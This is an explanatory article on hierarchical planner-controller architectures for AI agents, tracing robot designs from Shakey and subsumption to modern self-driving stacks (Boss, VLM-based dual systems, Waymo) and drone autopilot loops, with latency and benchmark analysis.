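# Slow planners and fast controllers: hierarchical architectures for AI agents

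## What is a planner-controller hierarchy, and why build one?

A planner-controller hierarchy splits an agent (a robot, a car, a drone, or a program that acts on its surroundings) into layers that run at different speeds. The slow upper layer, the planner, decides what the agent should do next and passes that decision down as a command, which may be a sentence, a function call, a path across a map or a vector of numbers. The fast lower layer, the controller, turns the command into actions and reacts to what happens meanwhile. It also reports success, progress, or failure with a reason back to the planner, and can ask for help. Many agents have more than two layers, with each middle layer acting as controller to the one above it and as planner to the one below.

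### One errand, down and back up

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The planner breaks the request into steps: go to the kitchen, find the cup, grasp it, come back. It sends the first step to the controller with a time limit of one minute. The controller then reads the range sensors and sets the wheel speeds many times a second, and it steers around a chair in the hallway without messaging the planner.

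Then the robot reaches the kitchen door, which is closed. Steering cannot open it, so the controller stops the wheels and reports to the planner that it failed because the door is closed. The planner is responsible for changing the situation, so it puts "open the door" ahead of "go to the kitchen" and sends down the new plan. If the door is locked, the controller reports a second failure, and the planner has to find another route or ask the person who wants the cup. Stanford University's *Robot System Architectures*, a chapter of course notes, describes a mail-delivery robot with the same problem. The layer that works the door handle should eventually recognise that it has failed and report this to the layer that gave the order.

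Poole and Mackworth give this traffic a compact formal description in *Hierarchical Control*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook. Each layer computes three functions:

- $\text{remember}: S \times P_l \times C_h \to S$
- $\text{command}: S \times P_l \times C_h \to C_l$
- $\text{tell}: S \times P_l \times C_h \to P_h$

Here $S$ is the layer's memory, $P_l$ is the signal from the layer below, and $C_h$ is the command from the layer above. The layer uses all three to update its memory and to produce a command $C_l$ for the layer below and a report $P_h$ for the layer above.

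Their worked example is a wheeled delivery robot that can steer but not stop, and that detects obstacles with a single whisker. The top layer holds a list of named places. It looks up the coordinates of the first place and sends them to the middle layer, without the name, along with a timeout of 200 steps. The middle layer heads for those coordinates, turning left whenever the whisker touches something. It then reports whether the robot arrived, but doesn't pass on the whisker readings. The example has a gap, because the top layer strikes the place off its list even if the robot never got there. With the same code, the cup robot would give up at the closed door and start looking for the cup while still in the hallway.

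### Update rate, latency and staleness

A layer's update rate is how many times per second it produces new output, measured in hertz (Hz). Its latency is the time between an observation and the output based on it. Staleness is the age of the observation that the agent's current command is based on.

If a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and its planner needs 2 s to get from a camera image to a decision, the car covers 30 m before the decision arrives. A controller running at 20 Hz produces new output every 0.05 s, during which the car covers 0.75 m.

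Thirty metres is the best case, because the car keeps following each command until the next one arrives. A command is already 2 s stale on arrival. If the planner starts on a fresh image as soon as it finishes the last, the next command takes another 2 s, by which time the observation behind the current one is 4 s old and the car has travelled 60 m since it was taken. In general, with latency $L$ and a steady update rate $f$, staleness climbs from $L$ to $L + 1/f$, then drops back to $L$ when the next command arrives. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb just after the planner takes its image cannot influence any planner command for almost 4 s, so the controller has to do the braking. The planner has to give commands that stay sensible for several seconds, such as "take the second exit", rather than ones like "steer two degrees left", which would be useless by the time they arrived.

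A high update rate does not guarantee low latency. A controller can produce 20 outputs a second and still base each one on an image from 0.3 s earlier. The car in the example then travels 4.5 m before it reacts to what the image shows.

### Why split the work

Agents separate planning from control because comparing routes or searching through sequences of actions can take a long and sometimes unpredictable amount of time, while a control loop has to finish every cycle before a short deadline. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, defines "fast" and "slow" relative to the rate at which the environment changes. If the environment changed slowly enough, or the planner were fast enough, the planner could run inside the control loop and the split would be unnecessary. Gat argued for the split on empirical grounds, because nobody had yet managed to build planners that fast for realistic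 environments. As computers improve, planners can run inside the control loop in more environments.

Splitting an agent into a planner and a controller also lets each layer use a simpler model of the world. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 1995) describes a robot planner in which the single step "unload" can represent a long routine. On one robot arm, that routine involved unfastening bolts and changing tools two or three times. Planning in larger steps greatly reduces the number of possible plans, because that number grows exponentially with plan length. Choosing among 10 actions at each of 30 small steps gives $10^{30}$ possible sequences, while choosing among 10 routines at each of 5 large steps gives $10^5$.

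The planner can then be quite simple, as Gat's robot Alfred shows. At a 1993 contest, Alfred was the only robot to complete an event in which robots had to find their position in a maze, search for a coffeepot and deliver it. Its planning layer used only exhaustive search over a small map. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

The simplification means that a planner cannot account for details that the lower layer hides from it. Bonasso and colleagues accept this limitation as long as the planner receives a report of whether each routine succeeded or failed, so that it can replan. Sometimes engineers can also bound the tracking error, the distance between the planned path and the path the body followed.

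### How robot builders arrived at it

The early approach, sense-plan-act, had all the parts but ran them one after another. The standard example is Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI worked on from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the project's technical reports. *Robotic Systems Architectures and Programming* (Kortenkamp and Simmons, 2008) describes how a sensing system turned the camera image into a model of the world, a planner worked out a series of actions from the model and a goal, and an executor sent those actions to the robot. It was right to make the goal explicit and search for steps that reach it, because the same program could then handle many tasks.

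It had no way to feed new information back in. The world could change while the planner was working, and if one step had an unexpected outcome, every later step ran in a situation it wasn't planned for. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop.

Shakey's design was less naive than this account suggests. According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, a program called PLANEX executed the plans, tracked the current state of the world and compared it with what the upcoming steps required. Below that, a "navigate to" routine made limited corrections to the robot's path as it moved. Fikes (1971), *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, appeared fifteen years before the best-known attack on sense-plan-act.

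Brooks (1986), working at MIT, objected in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* to controlling a robot through a chain of modules, because every module must be in place before the robot can run at all, and changing one tends to force changes in its neighbours. Brooks proposed layers of complete behaviours, each running from sensors to motors. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, level 2 heads for distant places that look reachable, and so on up to making plans. A higher layer takes over by replacing a signal inside a lower one, and the replacement lapses after a set time unless the higher layer renews it. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture.

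The main advantage of layering is that the lower layers keep doing something sensible when an upper layer is late. Brooks's robot wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for hours without hitting anything, although the people in its way took care to move slowly. When sonar errors led it to choose a destination behind a wall, it sat in front of the wall until a module that detected idleness started a search for a new destination. Only levels 0 and 1 were complete at that point, and level 2 was in progress.

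Subsumption then reached its limits. The most ambitious robot of this kind, Herbert, collected soda cans in an office, and Gat found no record of it ever completing the task without a mistake. One suspected cause was that upper layers acted directly on the internals of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Long-range goals were also hard to build in. Kortenkamp and Simmons point out that it is easy to make a mail robot of this type wander until it happens on the right offices, but much harder to make it visit them in the fastest order.

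Robot builders responded by putting the planner back on top of the reactive layer, with a sequencer between them. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) had proposed "reactive action packages", each of which pursues one goal while the robot is running and handles its own monitoring and replanning. Gat credits Firby's 1989 thesis with the earliest description of the three-layer architecture, and at least three groups, including Gat's and Bonasso's, built similar designs more or less independently. A reactive controller at the bottom runs feedback loops such as wall-following, a planner at the top does the slow search, and the sequencer in the middle chooses which loops to run and when to stop them.

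Bonasso and colleagues illustrate the sequencer with a robot that has to attach itself to a spacecraft. The package for this task contains two methods, a magnet if the hull is ferrous and a gripper if it is not, and both finish when a monitor detects that the robot has docked. The planner specifies only that the robot should attach itself. The sequencer stops or replaces the running skills when the awaited event occurs, a timeout expires, or the planner changes the plan.

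Gat explains the three layers by the information each has to keep. The controller stores next to nothing, so little can go out of date. The sequencer needs a record of the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried, and the planner works with predictions about the future.

The designers of these systems also expected routines to fail. Gat asks for control routines that "never fail to detect a failure", because routines that never fail are impossible on real robots. In Kortenkamp and Simmons's example, a routine for grasping a door knob should stop and report that it has missed instead of continuing to grasp at air. The top layer, the planner, was less essential than it looks in the diagrams. Bonasso and colleagues left it out of many of their projects, and on a robotic wheelchair the user gave the commands by pressing buttons.

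The Real-time Control System (RCS), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, spreads the same idea over many levels. It began in the 1970s as a controller for a laboratory robot. Albus (2002), in *4D/RCS*, describes a version for the US Army's experimental driverless vehicles, in which each level is about ten times slower than the one below it and looks about ten times further ahead:

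| Level | New output every | Plans extend |
|---|---|---|
| Servo | 5 ms | 50 ms |
| Primitive | 50 ms | 500 ms |
| Subsystem | 500 ms | 5 s (50 m at 10 m/s) |
| Vehicle | 5 s | 1 min (500 m at 10 m/s) |

In *RCS*, every level of the hierarchy, not just the top, has a planner and a fast executor with a buffer between them (Albus and Barbera, 2005). The planner keeps generating candidate plans, a model of the world predicts how each would turn out, and the best so far goes into the buffer. The executor reads the buffer on its own clock, so it always has a plan to follow and never waits for a better one. This solves the problem that had stalled the sense-plan-act robots.

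There is less evidence for the full design. The army vehicles regularly crossed more than a kilometre of rough terrain without human help, but only the three lowest levels were more or less complete. Albus concluded that the architecture could extend to much higher levels of performance, but this was a forecast.

### Names in current use

Both the planner and the controller are now often learned models. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text. It suits planning because it can, for example, look at a picture of a kitchen and write out the steps for fetching a cup. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs movements, so it can serve as a controller that receives commands such as "pick up the cup". The type of model doesn't determine its role, however. A VLA can also take a person's request directly, with no planner above it, and current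 robots divide the work in several ways.

Designers often call the planner "System 2" and the controller "System 1", labels borrowed from psychology. Poole and Mackworth cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of two levels in people, in which System 1 is fast, automatic and closed to introspection, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and open to it. Applied to a machine, the labels mean little more than "fast" and "slow". They don't specify the update rates, the form of the commands or what happens after a failure, and the part about introspection can mislead. Alfred's fast layer was less than 200 lines of code that a programmer could read in an afternoon, whereas a slow layer built from a large neural network may pass down a vector of numbers that nobody can interpret.

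## How do self-driving cars divide planning from control?

A self-driving car picks a route, chooses a manoeuvre such as a lane change, works out a trajectory (a path with a speed for every point on it), and moves the steering wheel and pedals to follow it. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls the first three jobs mission planning, behaviour planning and local planning. In the classical design, each of the four jobs has its own layer, and each layer commands the one below it. Newer designs merge some of these layers into neural networks or add a vision-language model, which changes what passes between the slow and fast parts of the car.

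### The classical stack

Boss was a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University, General Motors and several other partners rebuilt to drive itself. In 2007 it won the Urban Challenge, for which the US defence research agency DARPA had driverless cars cover 85 km among moving traffic. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, describe three planning layers on top of a vehicle controller:

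| Layer | Output | When it produces new output |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planner | Cheapest route to the next checkpoint | Each time the car observes a change in the road network |
| Behavioural layer | A goal for the motion planner, such as a point in a lane or a parking position, with a speed limit | When the route, the traffic or a progress report calls for it |
| Motion planner | A trajectory | Continuously |
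| Vehicle controller | Steering, throttle and brake | Continuously |

The top of this stack runs in response to events, whereas Albus had every level of the army vehicles run at a fixed rate. The trajectory layer often runs at a fixed rate too. The simulated driving test Bench2Drive uses 10 Hz, which would give a car at Boss's top speed of 48 km/h a new trajectory every 1.3 m.

The mission planner uses a graph whose nodes are waypoints from DARPA's map and whose edges are lanes. Each edge has a weight that reflects travel time, length and the complexity of the surroundings. The planner computes the path with the lowest total weight to the goal from every node, not only from where the car is. According to *Tartan Racing*, the team's technical paper for DARPA (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2007), this means that if Boss goes straight through an intersection where it should have turned, the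 best route from its new position is already in memory. The graph is also small enough for the planner to recompute all the paths quickly when the car finds a road blocked.

The behavioural layer is a state machine with three main behaviours: driving down a road, handling an intersection, and reaching a position in an open area such as a parking lot. When Boss follows another car, this layer sets the speed with

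$$v_{\text{cmd}} = v_{\text{lead}} + K\,(\text{gap}_{\text{actual}} - \text{gap}_{\text{desired}})$$

where $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the car in front and $K$ is a gain that engineers can tune. The desired gap is one vehicle length for every 10 mph, with a fixed minimum. At 30 mph, a 5 m car should keep 15 m back. If the gap has shrunk to 12 m and $K$ is 0.2 per second, the command is to drive 0.6 m/s slower than the car in front. This is a feedback loop of the kind that usually belongs at the bottom of a hierarchy, but here it sits in the middle, next to the other traffic rules.

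At an intersection, the behavioural layer tracks the vehicles that reached a stop line before Boss. When it is Boss's turn, the layer creates a "virtual lane" across the intersection. The motion planner can follow this lane like any other, so it doesn't have to determine who has right of way.

To follow a lane, the motion planner places a row of possible targets a fixed distance ahead, some on the centreline and some to either side. It generates two trajectories to each target, one smooth and one that starts with a sharp turn. Each trajectory consists of a speed profile over time and a curvature profile over distance. The planner adjusts three numbers (two curvature values and the path length) until a simulated car ends up at the right $x$, $y$ and heading. If $C$ is the gap between the target and where the simulated car ended up, and $p$ holds the three numbers, each correction is

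$$\Delta p = -\left[\frac{\partial C}{\partial p}\right]^{-1} C$$

which is Newton's method. The simulation includes the car's minimum turning circle, how fast the steering wheel can turn, its acceleration limits and the delay before it responds to a command. The vehicle controller can therefore follow the result directly. Before choosing, the motion planner scores all the candidates on distance to obstacles, distance from the centreline and smoothness, among other things.

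The motion planner reports its progress back to the behavioural layer, which picks a recovery manoeuvre if the car gets stuck. For this manoeuvre, the behavioural layer may send the motion planner to any location, not just to a point in a lane. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) write in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* that handling abnormal situations safely was an essential part of Boss's success.

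The weakness of this design is that engineers have to anticipate the situations a car will meet. Behaviours for roads, intersections and parking lots covered the Urban Challenge, but a police officer waving traffic around a crash doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, that perception errors grow as they pass from one stage to the next. A motion planner can only avoid obstacles that the perception software detects.

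### A vision-language model above the trajectory planner

VLMs have some general knowledge of police officers and crashes, which makes them attractive for high-level planning, but they are slow. Hu and colleagues call the usual compromise a "dual system", in which a VLM interprets the scene and a fast driving network produces the trajectory. Driving researchers tend to call the fast network a planner too, because it plans a trajectory, but in relation to the VLM it is the controller.

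The survey sorts these systems by what the VLM sends down, which can be a named manoeuvre, a few waypoints or internal features.

Senna is an example of the first kind. Its VLM writes a decision in ordinary language, and a separate driving network converts the decision into a trajectory. DiffVLA works similarly but leaves less room for misinterpretation, because its VLM picks one sideways and one forward manoeuvre from fixed lists. Each choice is passed down as a vector of zeros with a single 1. If the sideways list were "keep lane, go left, go right", then "go left" would be (0, 1, 0). The fast network starts from random noise and uses these vectors to guide its refinement into a trajectory. A person can read either kind of command, but the VLM can't use it to specify anything outside its vocabulary, such as how far or how soon to go left.

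DriveVLM's VLM reasons in text about the scene, names a manoeuvre and then writes out a few waypoints, which are coarse positions for the car. A conventional planner fills in the detailed trajectory between them. Because the command includes distances, the VLM has more influence but also more ways to be wrong. Hu and colleagues warn that with both kinds of explicit command, an ambiguous or mistaken output from the VLM can make the trajectory less safe.

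The third category, internal features, covers two kinds of system. In some, such as VLM-AD, the VLM labels and explains scenes only during training, and the car then drives without it, so there is no slow layer on the road. In others, the VLM runs in the car and its internal state feeds the fast network. ETA, for example, computes the VLM's features from earlier camera frames and merges them with features from the current one, so the car never waits for the VLM. Hu and colleagues note the drawback that people no longer have a command they can read.

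### Recorded drives and closed loops

The dual system seems to perform better in the survey's figures. On nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, DriveVLM's trajectories were on average 0.40 m from the human driver's path and had a collision rate of 0.27%. DriveVLM-Dual, which pairs the VLM with a fast planner, reduced these to 0.31 m and 0.10%.

These are open-loop scores. The model proposes a trajectory from a recording, evaluators compare it with the human driver's, and the recording continues unchanged. A model that drifts 30 cm towards the kerb never has to recover from the error. *AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes in its comparison a small network, Ego-MLP, that plans from the car's own motion with no view of the road. Its trajectories average 0.35 m from the human path, closer than DriveVLM's, although its collision rate is higher at 0.37%. Most driving is a continuation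 of the car's current motion, so a good distance score is weak evidence that a system understands the scene.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, meaning that the car's actions change what it meets next. It uses 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA, and reports a driving score out of 100 and the percentage of routes the car completes successfully. It is a harder test than nuScenes, but the simulator normally pauses while the model computes, so the scores usually don't reflect the main benefit of an architecture designed to save time.

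### Passing internal state instead of an instruction

AutoMoT is a detailed example of a latent command. Its slow part is a general-purpose VLM with 4 billion parameters, which Huang and colleagues use without further training. Its fast part is a network of about 1.6 billion parameters that they train from scratch to drive.

The two parts communicate through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer network looks things up in its own earlier computations. For each piece of input, every layer stores a key, which serves as an address, and a value, which holds the content. The slow part computes keys and values for the scene at some time $\tau$ and saves them in a cache. At a later time $t$ the fast part adds its own keys and values from the current camera and lidar data, and searches both sets together:

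$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q(t)\,[K_{\text{scene}}(\tau)\,\|\,K_{\text{act}}(t)]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{scene}}(\tau)\,\|\,V_{\text{act}}(t)]$$

Here $Q(t)$ is the fast part's query, $d$ is the length of each key and $\|$ joins two lists end to end. Training determines how much the fast part draws on the cached scene. The fast part then outputs manoeuvres for the next three seconds, six timed waypoints and a set of points along the road. A person can read the named manoeuvres, which come from the fast part, but not what the slow part passes down to it.

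Running both the slow and fast parts takes 117.3 ms per step (8.5 Hz), while reusing the slow part's cache takes 37.0 ms (27 Hz). The second figure excludes the 80.3 ms of computing time that the slow part still needs for every refresh. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a stale cache by giving the slow part images 1.0 s older than the fast part's. The average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.322 m to 0.324 m. This is only partly reassuring, because they measured it on nuScenes recordings, where even Ego-MLP does well.

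In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, AutoMoT scored 87.34 and completed 70.00% of the routes. An extra network that refines the trajectory raised these figures to 89.42 and 74.09%, but added 26 ms per step. TransFuser++, which learned from the same simulated expert driver but has no VLM, scored 84.21 and completed 67.27%. The difference between 70.00% and 67.27% is six of the 220 routes. The VLM may help more in situations that the simulator doesn't contain, which this benchmark can't test.

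A better-supported reason not to fine-tune the slow VLM is that doing so can weaken its general abilities. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the VLM on driving data, its score on a general object-counting test fell from 81.40 to 52.40. Its understanding of ordinary driving scenes barely changed (67.00 to 67.20), though its score on questions about the consequences of possible manoeuvres rose from 18.20 to 67.80. Engineers put a VLM in a car for its general knowledge, and a separate fast network lets them train for driving without erasing that knowledge.

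*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the company Hello Robotaxi, uses a different type of slow model, which has learned to predict how driving video continues and has no language output. Every second, it takes in new images from all around the car and updates a cache of keys and values. It never generates video on the road, because the fast network needs only the internal state that the video would be generated from. The fast network, about a seventh of the size, reads the cache without changing it. At every step, it also receives the current camera images through a small encoder that takes less than 20 ms.

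The timing follows the staleness rule $L$ to $L + 1/f$. On Bench2Drive an update takes 941.5 ms and a new one starts every 1.0 s, so the information in the cache can be up to 1.94 s old just before a new one replaces it. Wang and colleagues write this as two conditions:

$$T_p \ge T_u + \tau_w, \qquad \tau_w \le T_u$$

The slow model must be trained with a prediction horizon $T_p$ (here 2.0 s) at least as long as the update interval $T_u$ plus the computing time $\tau_w$, and it must finish each update before the next is due. The cached features are old, but they contain predictions of the present. Retraining with a horizon of only 1.0 s lowered scores on NAVSIM, another driving test, by 0.8 to 1.7 points.

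NAVSIM starts from recorded scenes and simulates the few seconds after the model commits to a trajectory. Its score, called PDMS, is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 5\,\text{EP} + 2\,\text{Comfort}}{12}$$

multiplied by 100. NC is zero if the car causes a collision, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area, so either mistake wipes out the whole score. The rest rewards a safe time to collision, progress and comfort. Researchers disagree about what to call this test. Hu and colleagues list it as closed-loop and Wang and colleagues as open-loop. The model gets no chance to respond to the results of its own driving, so it belongs with the recorded drives for present purposes.

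With the slow model in the main loop, SWIFT took 927.6 ms per decision and scored 93.9. With the slow model running in the background on a second processor, it took 198.4 ms and scored 94.2 or 94.0, depending on the age of the cache. The split therefore made decisions almost five times as fast without lowering the score. Most of SWIFT's lead over similar systems comes from a small scoring network that chooses among 53 candidate trajectories, and without it SWIFT scores 90.7. The slow model contributes less, since a version trained without the cache scored 87.9.

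On Bench2Drive, SWIFT scored 80.30 and completed 56.36% of the routes. Wang and colleagues then ran the test again without stopping the clock, so that the simulated traffic kept moving while commands were on their way:

| Delay before a command takes effect | Driving score | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms (standard test) | 80.30 | 56.36% |
| 100 ms | 75.62 | 52.12% |
| 500 ms | 50.24 | 16.67% |
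| 1000 ms | 11.32 | 0.91% |

This is the clearest evidence here for taking a slow model out of the control loop. With a delay of one second, about what the slow model needs for an update, the car completed two of 220 routes. SWIFT's actual latency in this test is 109.9 ms, so the row for 100 ms is a fairer estimate of how it would drive than its headline score. The test also gives reason for caution about other systems' Bench2Drive results, many of which come from slower models with the simulator paused.

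In both AutoMoT and SWIFT, the slow part describes the scene in a form that only the fast part can use. The fast part uses this description to choose the car's actions and no longer follows commands from the slow part.

### Calling the slow model only when needed

*From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DualDriveVLA, which combines two complete drivers. Both use the same design of trajectory planner, but one gets its view of the scene from a VLM and the other from an ordinary vision network. DualDriveVLA reverses the usual order by running the vision-only driver first. A small scoring network estimates how well that driver's trajectory would do on NAVSIM, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, the car uses the trajectory. Otherwise the VLM driver runs as well, and the scoring network chooses among the two trajectories and nine blends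 of them.

At the threshold Ang and colleagues recommend, the system calls the VLM in about 15% of scenes. It scores 91.00, against 90.80 for the VLM driver alone, and average latency falls from about 280 ms to 150 ms. Running both drivers in every scene raises the score to 92.10, and a selector that always chose the better of the two trajectories would reach 93.58.

The two drivers are good at different things. Ang and colleagues examined 279 scenes in which one did very well and the other very badly. The vision-only driver did better in 55 of 92 scenes of simple lane keeping. The VLM driver did better in 58 of 78 scenes at intersections, 12 of 15 at roadworks, and all 12 where the view was cluttered or blocked. These results fit the idea behind dual systems, that a car can handle routine driving quickly and needs deeper analysis for the rest.

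It's hard to tell in advance which driver a scene needs. Predicting the better driver from the networks' internal features raised the score only from 90.80 to 90.96, even with the best predictor. Scoring finished trajectories worked much better, so the fast driver has to produce one before the system can decide whether to call the VLM.

The average latency also understates the delay in difficult scenes. If the fast driver runs in every scene and the VLM adds 280 ms in 15% of them, the fast driver alone must take roughly 110 ms and the difficult scenes nearly 400 ms. A car at 15 m/s covers about 6 m in that time. The system is therefore slowest at intersections and roadworks, unless it keeps following a previous trajectory while it waits. NAVSIM doesn't penalize this delay. The gain of 0.20 points is too small to matter much, but it is useful that the car can skip the VLM in most scenes without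 losing accuracy on this test.

### Waymo's architecture

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the design behind the company's commercial robotaxi service as "Think Fast and Think Slow". The fast component is a sensor fusion encoder, which combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects with their properties, along with learned vectors that capture details such a list would leave out. The slow component is a driving vision-language model (VLM), which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model and then fine-tuned on driving data.

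The fast encoder and the slower VLM both feed a third component, the world decoder, so the slow part does not command the fast one as a planner would command a controller, despite the labels. The decoder predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates trajectories for the car. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes around it may be physically clear, so the fast encoder detects no obstacle in them. The VLM can signal that the area should be avoided, and the car turns round or takes another route. This signal is one of several inputs. If it comes late, the decoder can still use the fast encoder's output, whereas in a strict hierarchy the lower layer would still be following an old command.

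These models are too large to run in a car. Waymo trains a large "teacher" version and uses it to train a smaller "student" with the same structure. The student does the driving.

A separate onboard validation layer, the most traditional part of the design, checks the trajectory the student produces. Boss's motion planner also rejected trajectories that came too close to obstacles, but it had generated the candidates itself. Waymo puts the check outside the learned model, so a mistake in generating a trajectory need not be repeated in judging it. The check's independence still depends on its inputs, because the world decoder also produces signals for trajectory validation. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, a validator that relies on it will too.

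Waymo's account does not give update rates, the validation layer's rules, or what the car does after a rejection. Stopping is the obvious response, but stopped cars cause other problems. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo vehicles stalled at traffic lights that had lost power.

### One network or several

Tesla and the British company Wayve present their systems as the opposite of this modular design, with a single network that takes in sensor data and drives the car. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, grants that the company's earlier modular system was much easier to debug, but says that "codifying human values was really difficult". Boss's developers, for example, had to decide how far the car should move off the centreline for a smoother ride, and write the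 answer into a scoring function. A network that learns from human driving picks up thousands of such trade-offs without anyone stating them.

Another argument for a single network is that any fixed interface between modules loses information. If the perception module outputs a pedestrian as only a position and a speed, the planner has no information that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. Wayve also argues that one large model adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more data and computing power tend to beat hand-made structure eventually.

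Waymo's engineers accept much of this. Its co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Dragomir Anguelov, also of Waymo, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. A system with separate parts can therefore still be trained as a whole. When the world decoder makes a poor choice during training, the correction runs back through the decoder into both encoders, so they learn to supply the information the decoder needs.

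These systems keep some explicit outputs from the classical stack alongside the learned vectors. Waymo says it uses the objects and road maps that its model produces to check trajectories while the car drives, run realistic simulations efficiently, and give precise feedback in training. Engineers can also test the parts separately, for instance by comparing the encoder's list of objects with what was on the street. Dolgov considers a single network an easy way to start but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale, because of its latency, its poor spatial precision and the difficulty of proving it safe.

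The argument about proof is the strongest of the three, because faster chips and better training could fix the problems behind the other two. But a correct list of objects shows only that the encoder detected the pedestrian. The decoder's plan may still not account for the pedestrian, because the decoder also reads the learned vectors and may have relied on those. The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had explicit layers, so they don't make a car safe by themselves.

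The two camps are closer than their publicity suggests. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" beside the main network. Understanding AI suspects that it does a similar job to Waymo's fast encoder, though Wayve has published little about it. Waymo, meanwhile, has built a single network, EMMA, as a research project. EMMA maps camera images directly to trajectories, but Waymo's researchers concluded that its poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements made it hard to use on the road.

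No published comparison isolates the effect of the architecture on driving performance. On nuScenes, EMMA and AutoMoT both average 0.32 m from the human path, yet EMMA was not ready for the road despite that score. In closed-loop driving on Bench2Drive, the single-model system SimLingo scored 85.07, slightly below AutoMoT's 87.34, but the two systems also differ in their sensors and training data. Waymo has the most impressive record on real roads, with more than 100 million driverless miles and, by its own count, over ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That record reflects the whole operation, including the lidar, the maps and the choice of where to drive.

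## How do drones and other robots divide planning from control?

A quadcopter, a drone with four propellers, falls unless its motors correct its balance hundreds of times a second. A two-legged robot has much the same problem. Language models are far too slow for this, so engineers leave balancing to fast controllers and put the model at a higher level of the hierarchy. Robot designs differ in how many layers separate the model from the motors and in what those layers do.

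### The loops inside an autopilot

The Crazyflie is a palm-sized research drone with open flight software. *Controllers in the Crazyflie*, part of manufacturer Bitcraze's documentation, describes the drone's default autopilot as four nested feedback loops, including one for attitude (the drone's tilt and heading). Each loop compares a target with a measurement and passes a new target to the loop below.

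| Loop | Compares its target with | Sends down | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Estimated position | Target velocity | 100 Hz |
| Velocity | Estimated velocity | Target attitude | 100 Hz |
| Attitude | Estimated attitude | Target rotation rate | 500 Hz |
| Rotation rate | Gyroscope reading | Motor commands | 500 Hz |

Suppose the drone has to move one metre to the left. The position loop sets a leftward target velocity. A quadcopter can accelerate sideways only by tilting, so the velocity loop sets a target tilt to the left. The attitude loop converts the difference between the target and current tilt into a target rotation rate, and the innermost loop speeds up the motors on the right until the gyroscope measures that rate. The attitude and innermost loops run five times as often as the other two, because an outer loop works well only if the loop below it settles first.

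Each loop is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. It computes

$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

where $e$ is the target minus the measurement. The three constants set how strongly the output $u$ responds to the current error, to the error accumulated so far, and to how quickly the error is changing. The last term causes trouble when a planner suddenly moves the target, because $e$ jumps and its derivative briefly becomes enormous. Bitcraze's software therefore uses the rate of change of the measurement, $-dx/dt$, in place of $de/dt$. The two are equal while the target stays still. When the target jumps, the drone's measured position does not, so this term adds no spike. The autopilot can then cope better with a planner that sends a few widely spaced targets.

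*Controller Diagrams* shows a similar arrangement in PX4, an open-source autopilot for many kinds of aircraft. Its position loop sets the speed by multiplying the remaining distance by a constant and capping the result. With a constant of 1 per second and a cap of 5 m/s, a drone 20 m from its target flies at 5 m/s, starts to slow down with 5 m left, and is down to 1 m/s with 1 m left.

PX4 also limits thrust. It works out the vertical thrust first and leaves the remainder for horizontal movement:

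$$T_{xy} \le \sqrt{T_{\max}^2 - T_z^2}$$

If the drone needs 0.8 of its maximum thrust to follow the commanded height, at most 0.6 of the maximum is available for moving sideways. A drone that has to climb hard and dodge left at the same time will keep climbing but dodge more slowly than planned. It then drifts from its planned position even though every control loop is working as designed.

The autopilot has its own slow part, the navigator, which handles missions. According to PX4, most of its motion-sensor drivers take 1,000 samples a second and publish 250 readings a second, while the navigator runs considerably slower.

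### Where an outside planner connects

A program on another computer can take over from the navigator. According to PX4's *Offboard Mode (Generic/All Frames)*, the program can send a target position, velocity, acceleration, attitude or rotation rate, or direct settings for thrust and individual motors. PX4 disables the control loops that the command bypasses.

The right level of command depends largely on how long the program takes between decisions. If a planner sends "3 m/s north" and then needs 4 s for its next decision, the drone travels 12 m in the meantime. If it sends a position, the drone flies there and hovers. Positions, or routines built from them, therefore suit a language model. Only a program that can replace the whole autopilot should send motor commands.

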